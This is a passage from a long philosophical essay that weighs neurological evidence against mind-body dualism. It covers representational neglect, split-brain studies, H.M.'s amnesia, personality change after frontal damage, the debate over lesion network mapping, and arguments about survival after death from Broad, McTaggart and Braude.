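Bisiach and Luzzatti (1978), in *Unilateral neglect of representational space*, asked two patients in Milan to describe the Piazza del Duomo, which they both knew well. When the patients imagined looking at the cathedral from the far side of the square, they listed buildings on their right and omitted most of those on their left. When they imagined standing with their backs to the cathedral, they again listed buildings on their right, including ones they had just omitted, and left out buildings they had named from the other side.

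The patients could not bring to mind whatever lay to the left of where they imagined standing. They had not forgotten the buildings, since they could name them a few minutes later. Missing sensory input doesn't explain the omissions either, because the patients were imagining the square in both descriptions.

Researchers disagree about why. In *Brain and conscious representation of outside reality* (1981), Bisiach, Capitani and colleagues argued that the damage impairs the left half of the mental image itself. Others think the image is complete but attention is drawn to its right side. *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* describes reducing the bias by running water into the ear canal to stimulate the balance organ. On either explanation, a physical change in the brain distorts an act of remembering that the instrument theory seems to assign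 to the mind.

The effect is far from universal. *The relationship between visuospatial and representational neglect* (Bartolomeo, D'Erme and Gainotti, 1994) found that most right-hemisphere patients with neglect missed things only in real scenes. All those who neglected imagined scenes neglected real ones too. The review *Visuospatial Neglect* reports that a few other patients, with damage in the frontal lobe, parietal lobe or thalamus, neglect only imagined scenes. Dualists could say that the first group has lost only visual input, since these patients can still imagine whole scenes. But a loss of visual input can't explain the rare patients who see both sides of the room they are in but can imagine only one side of a room they aren't in.

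Descartes could have replied that brain damage would be expected to spoil a mental image of the square, but that the mind would still know the square has two sides. In the *Meditations* he distinguished imagining from understanding. He could understand a figure with a thousand sides without being able to picture it, and he thought that picturing required the mind to turn to the body.

If it did, though, we would expect patients to notice that something was wrong. Someone who fully understood that the cathedral stands in a square, and who could picture nothing to its left, might at least remark on the gap. Gennaro and Fishman point out that neglect patients often don't know that anything is missing. A defender of Descartes could say that the mind needs the brain for noticing, too. But noticing that a description makes no sense is close to what Descartes meant by understanding, so this reply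 gives up much of the independence he claimed for the mind.

### Picturing colours

The evidence from colour imagery is less clear. Oliver Sacks and Robert Wasserman described a painter, Jonathan I., who lost colour vision after a car accident. He still knew what colour things were but could no longer picture the colours. In 1985 David Levine, Joshua Warach and Martha Farah compared two patients. One had trouble with faces and colours and also had trouble describing them from memory, but could describe where things were. The other had trouble locating things both by sight and in imagination. In these patients, damage impaired the same aspects of vision and visual imagination.

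Other patients with achromatopsia seem to keep their colour imagery. Jeffrey Shuren and colleagues reported one in 1996, and Bartolomeo and colleagues another in 1997. Colour imagery is hard to test, because a person can know that tomatoes are red without picturing one. Testers therefore ask about things that people rarely put into words, such as which of two fruits is the darker red. In 1994 Luzzatti and Jules Davidoff described two patients with the reverse problem, who could name colours in front of them but struggled to recall the colours of familiar objects.

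Patients who keep their colour imagery are what the instrument theory predicts, but physicalists can explain them by supposing that imagining colours uses some brain areas that seeing colours doesn't. The patients with the reverse problem give this otherwise ad hoc explanation some support. The instrument theory has no similar explanation for the painter's loss of colour imagery. Its defenders could attribute the loss to further damage, but that would still be brain damage taking away something the mind was supposed to be able to do alone.

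### What a lesion cannot show

Strokes follow the blood vessels, so they often destroy several neighbouring areas at once and cut fibres that connect distant ones. L.M.'s damage extended beyond V5. DB, the patient who made blindsight famous, has metal clips in his head that prevent researchers from mapping his lesion accurately. He later recovered some sight, and Cowey wondered whether he really had blindsight.

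Brains also reorganize after an injury. GY was a child when he lost V1, and scans of him as an adult show unusual connections between visual areas, so his abilities may reflect this reorganization as much as the workings of a normal brain. Sepe, Panormita and colleagues (2026), in *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, reduced this problem by testing two monkeys only three to four weeks after removing part of V1 on one side. The monkeys seldom looked towards a dot on the blind side if it appeared without warning. They did so more often when the central spot they were watching vanished as the dot appeared, though they usually looked late or in the wrong direction first. Some residual ability therefore exists within weeks of the damage, but it is cruder than in monkeys tested long afterwards.

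An ability can also disappear when the tissue that carried it out survives. *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia* (2025) compared brain scans of 39 patients with their remaining vision on the blind side. The amount of V1 they had lost made no difference. The best predictor of poor vision was damage to the optic radiation, the bundle of fibres that carries signals from the thalamus to the visual cortex. Damage to V5 also mattered, but some patients with an intact V5 had no remaining vision. The fibres may be necessary for vision without producing it themselves.

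This matters more to identity theorists than to someone who defends only the dependence thesis. Even if the damage that ends colour experience is to connecting fibres, the experience still depended on the brain. But an identity theorist who says that seeing red *is* a particular kind of brain activity has to know which activity it is, and lesions alone won't show that.

Virtual lesions avoid some of these problems because they are made in healthy brains, which have no time to reorganize. In 1992 Beckers and Hömberg used a magnetic pulse to disrupt V5 in volunteers. For a fraction of a second after the pulse, the volunteers had trouble judging which way a pattern was moving.

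## Patients whose brain hemispheres were surgically separated

One operation for severe epilepsy cuts the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain, but leaves almost all of the brain's tissue in place. The corpus callosum is a band of more than 200 million nerve fibres. Seizures can spread across it from one hemisphere to the other, and some patients collapse without warning during a seizure. If drugs don't control the seizures, a surgeon may cut the band and sometimes a few smaller connections as well. Surgeons now rarely cut it completely, so there are few of these "split-brain" patients left to study.

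The patients matter to the dispute about dualism because Descartes thought that the mind, unlike any body, has no parts. If he was right, no operation could divide it. To test this, the psychologist William McDougall, a convinced dualist, asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut McDougall's corpus callosum if he ever became incurably ill (Corballis, 2010). McDougall expected his mind to stay whole, but Sherrington never did the operation.

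### A word on the left

Doctors who studied split-brain patients in the early 1940s found almost nothing wrong with them. Sperry (1977), in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness*, explains how experimenters later found the effects those doctors had missed. In ordinary life both hemispheres receive much the same information, because the eyes move around and many signals go to both sides. The effects appear when an experimenter sends information to only one side. Colwyn Trevarthen tested split-brain monkeys using polarizing filters, so that each hemisphere received a different picture from the same panel. When a monkey chose a panel and got food, one hemisphere might be receiving a picture of a circle and the other a cross. When he then tested each hemisphere separately, he found that the monkey had learned to choose circles with one and crosses with the other.

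In the 1960s Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing human patients. In a typical trial, the patient looks at a dot in the middle of a screen, and the word "key" appears to the left of it, too briefly for him to turn his eyes towards it. Signals from the left half of the visual field go to the right hemisphere. With the corpus callosum cut, they can't easily reach the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people. The experimenter asks the patient what he saw, and he says he saw nothing. She then asks him to reach behind a partition with his left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls, and find the matching object. He feels several objects and picks out the key, but he still can't say what he is holding, because touch signals from the left hand also go mainly to the right hemisphere. If the word appears to the right of the dot, he reads it aloud without difficulty.

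Researchers often say that the right hemisphere saw the word and the left did not. This wording is convenient, but it assumes that each hemisphere is a subject that can see, which is the point in dispute. Wilkes (1980), in *More Brain Lesions*, considers a patient who has a screw in his left hand and says it is a matchbox. When asked to pick out a picture of the object with that hand, he points to the picture of a screw. It is hard to say whether he knows what he was holding.

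Sperry thought there were two conscious minds, one for each hemisphere. To find out how much the right hemisphere can do, he and Eran Zaidel fitted two patients with a contact lens that blocked half of the visual field wherever they looked. One of them, a 21-year-old known as L.B., looked at photographs in his left visual field and judged them with his thumb. He gave a thumbs-up to Churchill and a thumbs-down to Hitler. This was before Watergate, and for Richard Nixon he hesitated and then held his thumb level. He gave his own photograph a thumbs-down and grinned sheepishly. When the experimenters questioned the patients aloud, they couldn't say what the pictures were, though they might remark that one was "something nice". The emotion had apparently crossed through the brainstem, which the surgeon leaves intact, without the information about what was in the picture.

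Sperry acknowledged that the division was incomplete. Both hemispheres receive signals from the face, and they share moods, so he compared the result to a doubling of the mind rather than a split down the middle.

### Two patients who answered with either hand

Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients behave much like anyone else and say they feel unchanged. In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) argued that their consciousness is undivided in the laboratory too. They tested two patients, DDC and DDV, whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. On the textbook account, a patient can respond to a picture on the left only with the left hand. But DDC and DDV could report when something appeared, wherever it was in the visual field, and they recognized its location, orientation and identity well above chance.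 It made no difference whether they responded with the left hand, the right hand or in speech. The type of response also made no difference on trials where they felt confident, and the researchers took confidence as a sign of conscious seeing.

The patients still could not compare things across the two halves of the visual field. DDC, for example, could not tell whether two pictures on opposite sides were the same. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious perceiver. Neuroskeptic reports in *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?* that both patients said that they saw the whole visual field and controlled their whole body, and that no other conscious agent seemed to be present. This testimony is weaker than it sounds, because if the right hemisphere had its own stream of consciousness, the patients' spoken answers would probably leave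 it out.

In the letter *Unifying control over the body* (2018), Volz, Hillyard, Gazzaniga and colleagues offered other explanations. Intact connections through the midbrain might carry rough information about where something is. Each hemisphere also has some control over the hand on its own side, so the right hemisphere might guide the right hand when a patient points. Neither route easily explains correct spoken answers. For these, Volz and colleagues suggested cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere produces a small movement or other signal that the other can use.

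L.B. gives a good example of cross-cueing. In an experiment from 1971, he could name any digit from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but the larger the digit, the longer he took. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". From his accuracy alone, he would have seemed simply to be reading the digits. Volz and colleagues complained that Pinto's team had not reported reaction times for the experiments with spoken answers. Those times might have revealed a similar strategy.

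They also described the results differently, saying that when the response came from the "wrong" side, the patient could report a picture's location but not its identity. Pinto and colleagues say that the patient also identified pictures at above-chance rates. The difference matters because a small eye movement could easily signal "left" or "right", but could hardly signal which of many pictures had appeared. Cross-cueing could still work with a small set of pictures.

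A later study of DDC, *Visual integration across fixation*, found that he was very poor at matching pictures across the two halves of the visual field, yet felt confident in his answers. When the task made him work slowly and in sequence, he could combine information from both sides. The study attributes this to a slow conscious process that spans both hemispheres, but cross-cueing would also take time, so it could explain the result too.

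DDC might not have a single unified experience even if one agent controls everything he does. Schechter and Bayne (2021), in *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, distinguish unity of agency from unity of experience and doubt that unity of experience is compatible with DDC's results. If he saw both pictures in one experience, it is puzzling that he couldn't tell whether they matched.

### One centimetre of fibres

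Recent work with a new group of patients supports the older picture, though the group was small. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) gave simple bedside tests to three patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely and a fourth, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. According to UC Santa Barbara, BT's surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped because an artery was becoming congested.

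In one test, an experimenter touched a spot on a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same spot with the thumb of either the same hand or the other hand. TJ, whose connection between the hemispheres was completely cut, was right in all 26 trials with the same hand but in only 4 of 30 with the other. Guessing would have given about 7. When she held an object in her left hand, she insisted she felt nothing, though she could accurately locate touches on that hand. BT got all his trials right with either hand. He also named objects in his left hand and compared numbers of fingers across his visual field.

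The other complete cases are less clear. NR named three of five objects he held in his left hand, when guessing would have given one. The researchers count this as a failure because five trials are too few to show that he beat chance, but it is hardly evidence that he couldn't do it. Bekir and colleagues think their results support cross-cueing as an explanation of Pinto's results. But they tested the three complete cases between six months and about three years after surgery, while Pinto's patients had decades to adapt.

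Brain scans of the same new group of patients agree with the bedside tests. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, measured how closely activity in the two hemispheres rose and fell together. This coordination remained widespread in patients with partial cuts, even in the one with only a centimetre of fibres intact, but broke down across the brain in patients with complete cuts. Sperry had already reported that a strand of about that size was enough to preserve integration in animals. According to a conference abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* (2025), the connections below the cortex were not enough to support widespread coordination in computer simulations.

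*Interhemispheric functional connectivity* describes a patient whose surgeon had cut the connections between the hemispheres four decades earlier. Some networks still spanned both hemispheres, and the patient could match shapes across the visual field. The hemispheres are evidently more separated in some patients than in others, and Pinto's patients may be among the less divided.

### Descartes's argument and its successors

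In the Sixth Meditation, Descartes wrote that he could divide any body in thought but could find no parts in himself as a thinking thing. He argued that losing a foot would take away no part of his mind. He concluded that the mind cannot be the body, since a body is divisible and a mind is not. He denied that willing, sensing and understanding are parts of the mind, because one and the same mind does all three.

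With this reply, Descartes could account for dissociations such as losing motion vision but keeping colour vision, since one undivided mind might lose one of its abilities. Split-brain patients raise a different problem, because each hemisphere keeps a range of abilities and the subject who has them seems to divide. Descartes may also have found no parts in his mind because introspection doesn't reveal them, just as it doesn't reveal neurons.

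Later dualists have relied less on introspection. In *The Emergent Self* (1999), the philosopher William Hasker argues from the unity of consciousness. Someone who sees a red book beside a blue cup sees them together in one experience. If one person saw only the book and another saw only the cup, nobody would see both. Hasker argues that a brain is in the same position, because whatever it does consists in what its parts do, and no part sees the whole scene. He concludes that something must be aware of the whole scene without dividing the work among parts, and that no physical system can do this.

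Physicalists usually reject the comparison with two people. Two strangers don't exchange signals as parts of the visual system do, and if enough of the right signals pass between the parts, the system as a whole may see both objects even though no part does. Hasker would answer that exchanging signals only gives more parts more information. This is difficult to settle by reflection alone, but split-brain patients provide relevant evidence. If seeing things together depends on signals passing between parts of the brain, cutting the route those signals take should disrupt it. This account predicts both DDC's failure to compare pictures and BT's success. If a subject without parts does the uniting, it is unclear why it should need the corpus callosum.

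A dualist could say that the brain has to combine the signals before passing them to the mind. Descartes thought something like this, and he placed the mind's point of contact in the pineal gland partly because it is single, unlike most of the brain, so the images from the two eyes could merge there before reaching the soul. But this means that the brain unites the signals rather than the soul. Hasker can explain more easily than Descartes why damage to the brain affects the soul's unity, because he believes that the brain generates the soul, somewhat as a magnet generates a field.

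Swinburne imagines an operation that goes further than the real one, in which surgeons put each of a person's hemispheres into a different body and two people wake up with some of her memories. She might be one of them, or the other, or neither, and Swinburne holds that knowing what had happened to every atom would not settle which. He concludes that her identity depends on something non-physical, her soul. Derek Parfit, who made such cases famous, thought instead that once we know how the two people are related to the original person, there is nothing more to find out.

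### How many streams of consciousness?

Parfit also discussed the actual patients in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He accepted that they have two separate streams of consciousness during the experiments and used this to argue against the idea that experiences are unified because one subject has them. He imagined being able to divide his own mind during a physics exam, work out a problem in two ways at once, and then reunite the halves. Each line of thought would be unified, and in each he would be unaware of the other, but both would be his.

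A soul without parts could have two streams of consciousness, but then two experiences could belong to the same soul without being experienced together. The soul would no longer explain the unity that Hasker wants it to explain. If patients instead have two souls, either the surgery creates the second or everyone has two from the start. If the surgery creates it, whether a patient has one soul or two might depend on a centimetre of spared fibres. Few dualists would want to say that everyone has two souls, though Sperry describes Roland Puccetti's argument that everyone has two minds, based partly on the fact that a person can remain conscious after surgeons remove either hemisphere.

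In a 1971 paper on these patients, Thomas Nagel concluded that no whole number of minds fits them. They are too integrated in daily life to count as two people and too divided in the experiments to count as one. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* quotes his doubts about the idea of "a single subject of experience and action". His conclusion is the hardest one for a believer in partless souls to accept, because the number of such souls must be whole. Swinburne's approach suggests that there is a definite number of subjects but the experiments can't reveal it. That is consistent, but it gives up on learning the number from the patients.

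On a related proposal, which Schechter and Bayne think may be right, the patient's consciousness is partly unified. The patient might experience a mood together with what he sees on the left, and also together with what he sees on the right, without experiencing the two sights together. If one soul had all three experiences, it would be hard to explain why it didn't experience the two sights together.

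Tim Bayne had earlier proposed that patients have only one stream of consciousness at any moment, which switches between the hemispheres as attention shifts. In one experiment, Jerre Levy, Trevarthen and Sperry showed patients a face made from halves of two different faces. When patients named the person, they mostly went by the right half of the picture, and when they picked out a matching face, they mostly went by the left half, whichever hand they used. Switching would produce roughly this pattern. When a patient became absorbed in a task, Sperry sometimes wondered whether consciousness had moved entirely to one hemisphere.

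Other results suggest that both hemispheres are conscious at once. Volz and colleagues cite an experiment in which patients searched for a target about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two halves of the visual field. Dividing the display did not help healthy people. Sperry saw patients shake their heads in disgust at wrong answers they had just given aloud. Bayne can reply that one of the two processes is unconscious, since healthy brains do much without consciousness. His account fits the idea of a partless soul better than the others do, because on his account there is always one subject with one stream of consciousness, and the brain only determines what that subject experiences next.

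The dualist neurophysiologist John Eccles held that the self stays in contact with only the left hemisphere, while the right works without it. (Penfield also thought the self stayed single, but linked it to the brainstem.) Eccles's view leaves the soul undivided, but it means that the right hemisphere recognizes faces, judges politicians and produces an embarrassed grin without a self. *A divided mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes a teenage patient, P.S., who could spell out answers with his left hand to questions whose key words reached only his right hemisphere. Asked what job he would choose, he spelled "automobile race", though he had said aloud that he wanted to be a draughtsman. If the right hemisphere can have ambitions without a soul, dualists need a reason to think that the left hemisphere needs one.

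### What dualists can take from Pinto's result

A critic of identity theory can use Pinto's findings to argue that if the mind stays whole after surgeons separate the hemispheres, its unity can't come from the brain. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* points out that even patients whose left hand seems to act against their wishes don't report another personality inside them, and cites the studies by Pinto's group.

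But the surgery leaves the brainstem and many connections below the cortex intact, and these are enough at least for the hemispheres to share emotion and to coordinate attention in some tasks. Hardly anyone thinks a person would stay unified if the two halves had no connection at all. The behaviour that seems to show one perceiver may also come from cues passed between two perceivers.

This argument also has to explain why DDC, in Pinto's study, could not tell whether pictures in the two halves of the visual field matched. A single soul aware of both halves should be able to tell. A dualist can say that the brain does the comparing, but then the soul experiences both pictures side by side and can't notice that they differ. That is strange if the soul is supposed to do the thinking.

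Physicalism doesn't require any particular number of conscious agents in a split-brain patient. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers from both camps, explains that theories of how the brain supports consciousness have different implications for these patients. Integrated information theory implies that a split brain has two conscious agents, because each half is much more integrated within itself than with the other. Recurrent processing theory doesn't require such integration, so it allows for a single agent. A finding that consciousness stays unified would therefore be evidence against some theories of how the brain supports consciousness, but not evidence for souls.

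De Haan and colleagues suggest an experiment that might settle how many agents there are in a split-brain patient. The patient would choose one of four options and indicate the choice only by imagining something, such as a particular activity, while a scanner recorded each hemisphere separately. If there were two agents, their choices should often differ. If the choices always agreed, there might be one agent, or two that had found a way to cue each other without moving.

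## Loss of memory and change of character after brain damage

Brain damage can take away a person's memories or her character, sometimes one without the other. She would still be recognizably herself if she lost her colour vision, but after either of these losses her family may feel that she isn't. Memory and character are also what most people who hope to survive death expect to keep.

### H.M.

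Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until he died in 2008, began having major seizures at 15, and drugs failed to control them. William Scoville, a neurosurgeon in Hartford, Connecticut, operated on him in 1953. Scoville had been removing tissue from the inner side of the temporal lobe in psychotic patients, and had noticed by chance that two who also had epilepsy had fewer seizures afterward. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, recordings did not show where H.M.'s seizures started, so Scoville operated on both sides. He removed nearly all of the amygdala and much of the hippocampus, a curved structure just behind it. *Cerebral localization of higher functions* reports that H.M. lost the front two-thirds of the hippocampus. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* reports that about the rear half of its main body survived, though nobody established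 whether it worked.

The operation eased the seizures, but H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events or facts. He could keep something in mind for about 30 seconds. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* describes how he failed to recognize the hospital staff, couldn't find his way to the bathroom, and had forgotten the death of his favourite uncle three years earlier. His early memories and personality seemed normal. His IQ was 116 at the age of 44 and 112 in his early seventies.

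He could also still learn skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner gave him a drawing of a star with a double outline and asked him to trace a line between the two edges while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Most people find this awkward at first. Over three days H.M. made fewer and fewer errors, although he never remembered having tried it before.

Until the 1950s many psychologists followed Karl Lashley, who thought that memory depended on how much of the cortex was intact and hardly at all on which part. *A little history goes a long way* attributes much of the change in that view to Milner's studies of patients with temporal-lobe damage. One of them, H.M., had lost one kind of memory almost completely although most of his cortex was intact.

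Descartes could have accepted some of this, since he thought that remembering particular events requires traces in the brain. But he also believed in an intellectual memory that belongs to the mind alone, and it is hard to find any sign of one in H.M. Someone with such a memory might forget yesterday's breakfast but remember an argument he had understood yesterday. H.M. lost new facts almost as thoroughly as new events. It is also awkward for Descartes that the operation spared a manual skill, which dualists have been happy to attribute to the body, but took away conscious recollection, which they would normally attribute to the mind.

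### Phineas Gage and the legend

The most famous case of changed character is much less well documented. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont, and he survived. In the popular version, which Gennaro and Fishman repeat, the accident made him stubborn, impulsive and rude, and his friends said he was "no longer Gage".

The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan checked the original records for his book *An Odd Kind of Fame* (2000) and found that almost everything known about the change in Gage's character comes from a few hundred words by his doctor, John Harlow. Harlow published the most important of them in 1868, eight years after Gage died. Later writers added drunkenness, boasting and an inability to hold down a job, but Macmillan found no good evidence for these. Gage worked at a livery stable and then drove stagecoaches in Chile for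 about seven years, work that would have required him to keep to a timetable, manage a team of horses and get on with passengers. Macmillan thinks the worst of the change probably lasted only a few years.

It also isn't certain which parts of Gage's brain the bar destroyed. *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimerʼs disease* lists damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex on both sides, but two later reconstructions from Gage's skull confine the damage to the left side. So the case supports only the claim that a frontal injury changed how one man behaved for a time.

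### A tumour that grew back

In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a better case. Their patient was a 40-year-old schoolteacher in Virginia who, around 2000, began collecting pornography, including images of children, and then made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him of child molestation. He failed a treatment programme because he kept asking people there for sex. The day before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache, and doctors found a tumour the size of an egg pressing on his right orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eye. *From Neuroscience to Law* also reports that he had trouble with some movements and seemed unconcerned that he had urinated on himself.

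After surgeons removed the tumour, the urges faded. He completed a second programme and moved back in with his family. About a year later his headaches returned and he was secretly collecting pornography, and a scan showed that the tumour had partly regrown. The urges subsided again after a second operation.

It matters most that the urges returned with the tumour and went away with it a second time. If they had faded only once, the shock of the conviction or the programme might have been responsible. On that explanation, their return and second disappearance along with the tumour would be a strange coincidence.

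What the tumour did is less clear. CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior* quotes Burns as saying that the tumour may have released urges the schoolteacher already had. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, reviewed 64 cases in which a neurological condition preceded sexual offences against children. He argues that most look like a general loss of restraint rather than a new sexual interest. That fits the schoolteacher, who also propositioned nurses.

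A dualist might welcome this reading. The man knew that what he was doing was wrong, and Descartes thought that the body supplies passions which the soul has to master. The dualist could say that the tumour only strengthened the man's temptation, or removed a bodily restraint, and left his conscience intact. But he told doctors that "the pleasure principle overrode" everything else, and he lost the ability to resist temptation when the tumour grew and regained it when the tumour was removed. That ability is a large part of what dualists from Descartes to Penfield have meant by the will.

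### Frontotemporal dementia

Tumours like this are rare, but behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia regularly changes people's character. It destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually from late middle age. Patients become tactless, apathetic or indifferent to people they used to love, and some develop rituals or a craving for sweets. In the early years their memory is often fairly good, so families tend to suspect a marital crisis or depression before dementia. H.M. had the opposite combination, a ruined memory and an unchanged personality. Together, H.M. and these patients form a rough double dissociation between memory and character.

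Many of these patients break the law for the first time in their lives. In 2015 Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues found criminal behaviour that had begun during the illness in 37% of 171 patients with this dementia, and in 8% of 545 patients with Alzheimer's disease. The lower rate in Alzheimer's patients shows that dementia alone doesn't explain the 37%. Most offences in such studies are things like shoplifting, traffic violations and unwanted advances.

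### Mapping the lesions of people who turned to crime

Gage's injury was at the front of his brain, while Charles Whitman, who murdered 16 people in 1966, had a tumour in the right temporal lobe. Damage in such different places can precede antisocial behaviour. In *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (2018), Darby, Horn and colleagues used a technique called lesion network mapping to look for what these places have in common.

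A search of the medical literature found 17 patients whose crimes were clearly linked in time to a brain lesion. Fifteen had no criminal record before the lesion, and two stopped offending after treatment. Twelve had committed violent crimes. Nine lesions were in the middle or lower frontal lobe, six were in the temporal lobe and two were elsewhere, so no single region was damaged in all 17 patients.

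The researchers traced each lesion onto a standard brain. Because a lesion may disturb distant regions that usually work with the damaged one, they then used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to find the regions where activity normally rises and falls with activity at the lesion site. They overlaid the resulting 17 maps and found that all 17 lesion sites were linked to the lower orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes. This pattern differed from that of 63 lesions that had caused other neurological problems. The linked regions overlapped with those that are active when healthy people make moral decisions, weigh rewards or work out what others are thinking. The map was nearly the same for another 23 offenders, whose lesions may or may not have come before their crimes.

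Darby and colleagues did not scan or test any of the patients, so they did not know whether the distant regions were disturbed or whether the patients' moral judgement had changed. They also warned against using the map to predict crime. Violence or crime follows only about 9% of traumatic brain injuries and 14% of frontal-lobe injuries. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that doctors rarely write up patients whose lesions did not lead to violence or crime.

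In January 2026 the method itself came under attack. Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed that it boils down to simple arithmetic. Take a table, C, with a row and a column for every brain region, in which each entry says how closely two regions' activity rises and falls together in healthy people. A lesion in region *i* picks out row *i*. For any region *r*, the finished map is

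map(*r*) = sum over all patients of the average of C(*i*, *r*) across the regions *i* that the patient's lesion covers.

Every study uses the same table, and only the choice of rows differs. If the lesions are scattered, their rows are roughly a random sample, so their sum tends to resemble the sum of all the rows, whatever the patients suffered from. With 20 to 25 scattered lesions, the two sums already correlate above 0.6. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found a significant trace of the sum of all the rows in 78 of 102 published maps, and in several cases they got much the same map after moving the lesions to random places.

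Michael Fox, who helped to develop the method and co-wrote the 2018 study, defends it with his colleague Shan Siddiqi. *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports their argument that comparing the lesions with those behind other symptoms, as the 2018 study did, removes the shared pattern. Van den Heuvel doubts that any extra test can help when every map comes from the same table. *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real lesions agree with each other more than the same lesions do when moved around the brain at random 10,000 times. The maps for amnesia, stuttering and loss of vision passed, and the one for migraine failed. The paper did not test crime, so the crime network is best treated as a hypothesis until someone runs that test on the 17 lesions.

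A physicalist doesn't need to win this dispute. Gennaro and Fishman stress that the dependence thesis doesn't require mental abilities to have fixed locations in the brain, and the schoolteacher's tumour would be just as striking if nobody had ever mapped a brain network. The dispute matters more to someone who wants to identify a trait such as self-restraint with the activity of a particular circuit.

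### Broad's objection

In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad argued that cases like these are a problem for the instrument theory, in a passage that Gennaro and Fishman quote at length. Broad starts with a man who forgets certain events after a head injury. An instrument theorist might say that the man still remembers them and has only lost the power to tell anyone. But people do sometimes lose only that power, and it feels quite different to them from forgetting. If the man's memories later return, it seems to him that the contents of his mind have changed.

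The theorist could instead say that the man's general power of remembering is intact, and that the injury only prevents him from recalling certain events, as a blindfold prevents someone from seeing. Broad replies that the mind would then have only very general powers, and every particular use of them would depend on the body.

Broad's second example is a cheerful, benevolent man who becomes morose and murderous after an injury. If the injury left his mind unchanged, he must still be cheerful and benevolent, but now express it by scowling and attacking people with carving knives. Nobody could then know what anyone's character really is. Broad concludes that what is left of the mind is "so abstract and indefinite" that it doesn't deserve to be called a mind.

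The schoolteacher's case gives the instrument theorist the best chance of a reply, since part of him went on disapproving of his behaviour. Frontotemporal dementia is harder to answer, because patients often see nothing wrong with how they behave and show no sign of a kinder self that disapproves. But this lack of insight also weakens one of Gennaro and Fishman's arguments, that people with brain damage can tell by introspection that their minds have changed. The argument works for forgetfulness and drunkenness, but when character changes, the evidence usually comes from the family.

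Broad did not think he had shown that nothing survives death. He took seriously the idea that a mind is a compound of a living brain and some "psychic factor", neither of which is a mind on its own, much as a chemical compound has properties that its elements lack. Part of a person might then outlast the body without itself being a person. Olson later compared a similar view to two singers in a duet.

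### Could the need for a brain end with the body?

Other believers in survival accept that brain damage damages the mind itself, but deny that this settles whether the mind survives death. J. M. E. McTaggart, an atheist who believed in immortality, argued in 1906 that even if we need a brain to think while we have bodies, it doesn't follow that we would need one without a body. The body might impose this limitation, which would then end when the body did. A man shut in a house can see the sky only through the windows, he wrote, but it would be rash to infer that he couldn't see it if he walked outside.

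In 2003, the American philosopher Stephen Braude offered a more modern comparison, to a portable device that can run on its battery or on the mains. Plugging it in may improve its performance, but also exposes it to power surges that can impair or disable it. Life in a body might be like running on the mains, and life after death like running on the battery.

Gennaro and Fishman use against McTaggart the familiar objection to the filter theory that, if it were true, brain damage should enhance the mind. But McTaggart compares a mind that has a brain to someone inside a house, who can see out only through the windows. Dirtying a window doesn't improve the view for someone still indoors. Gennaro and Fishman also argue that the effects of brain damage are very likely if the mind depends entirely on the brain, and very unlikely if it can operate independently. The second claim also fails against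 McTaggart, because if a mind needs its brain for as long as it has one, we should expect brain damage to have the effects it does.

Their better answer is that Braude gives no reason to believe that minds have a battery. He has shown that survival is possible, and they accuse him of treating that as if it made survival reasonable to believe. They add that we know how a laptop can draw on two sources of power, but have no evidence of a second source for minds. Everything observed so far, including the way a dementia patient's mind fails as the disease spreads, suggests that nothing is left at the end, though late lucidity in some dying patients is a possible exception. Braude's comparison also fits poorly with anaesthesia. A laptop switches to its battery when the mains fails, but when propofol disrupts a patient's cortex, the patient doesn't switch to anything. Braude would have to say that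 the switch happens only at death, and explain why.

These answers count only against survival after death. A substance dualist such as Swinburne, who thinks that the soul can't function without a brain unless God or a change in the laws of nature intervenes, can agree that there is no natural battery. Property dualists can also agree, and they have even less reason to expect an afterlife, because on their view there is no soul to keep having experiences after the brain dies.

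Gennaro and Fishman also object that laptops have parts, whereas dualists have traditionally held that the soul has none and is therefore indestructible. This counts against one old argument for immortality, and against dualists who use the laptop comparison while holding that the soul has no parts. But a dualist can accept that the soul has parts. Against substance dualism itself, Gennaro and Fishman rely mostly on other arguments, for example that if souls moved brains, we might expect neurons to fire without any physical cause, and nobody has detected this.

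Their last question is how a damaged mind would get its memories back after death, and whether God would have to restore them. H.M.'s case makes this problem more acute. He lived for 55 years after his operation and formed almost no lasting memories of those years. A new source of power might restore his ability to remember, but it could not bring back memories he had never stored. For him to remember those years after death, either his soul must have kept a full record that he could not consult, or someone else would have to supply one.

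## Changing perception and memory in monkeys and mice

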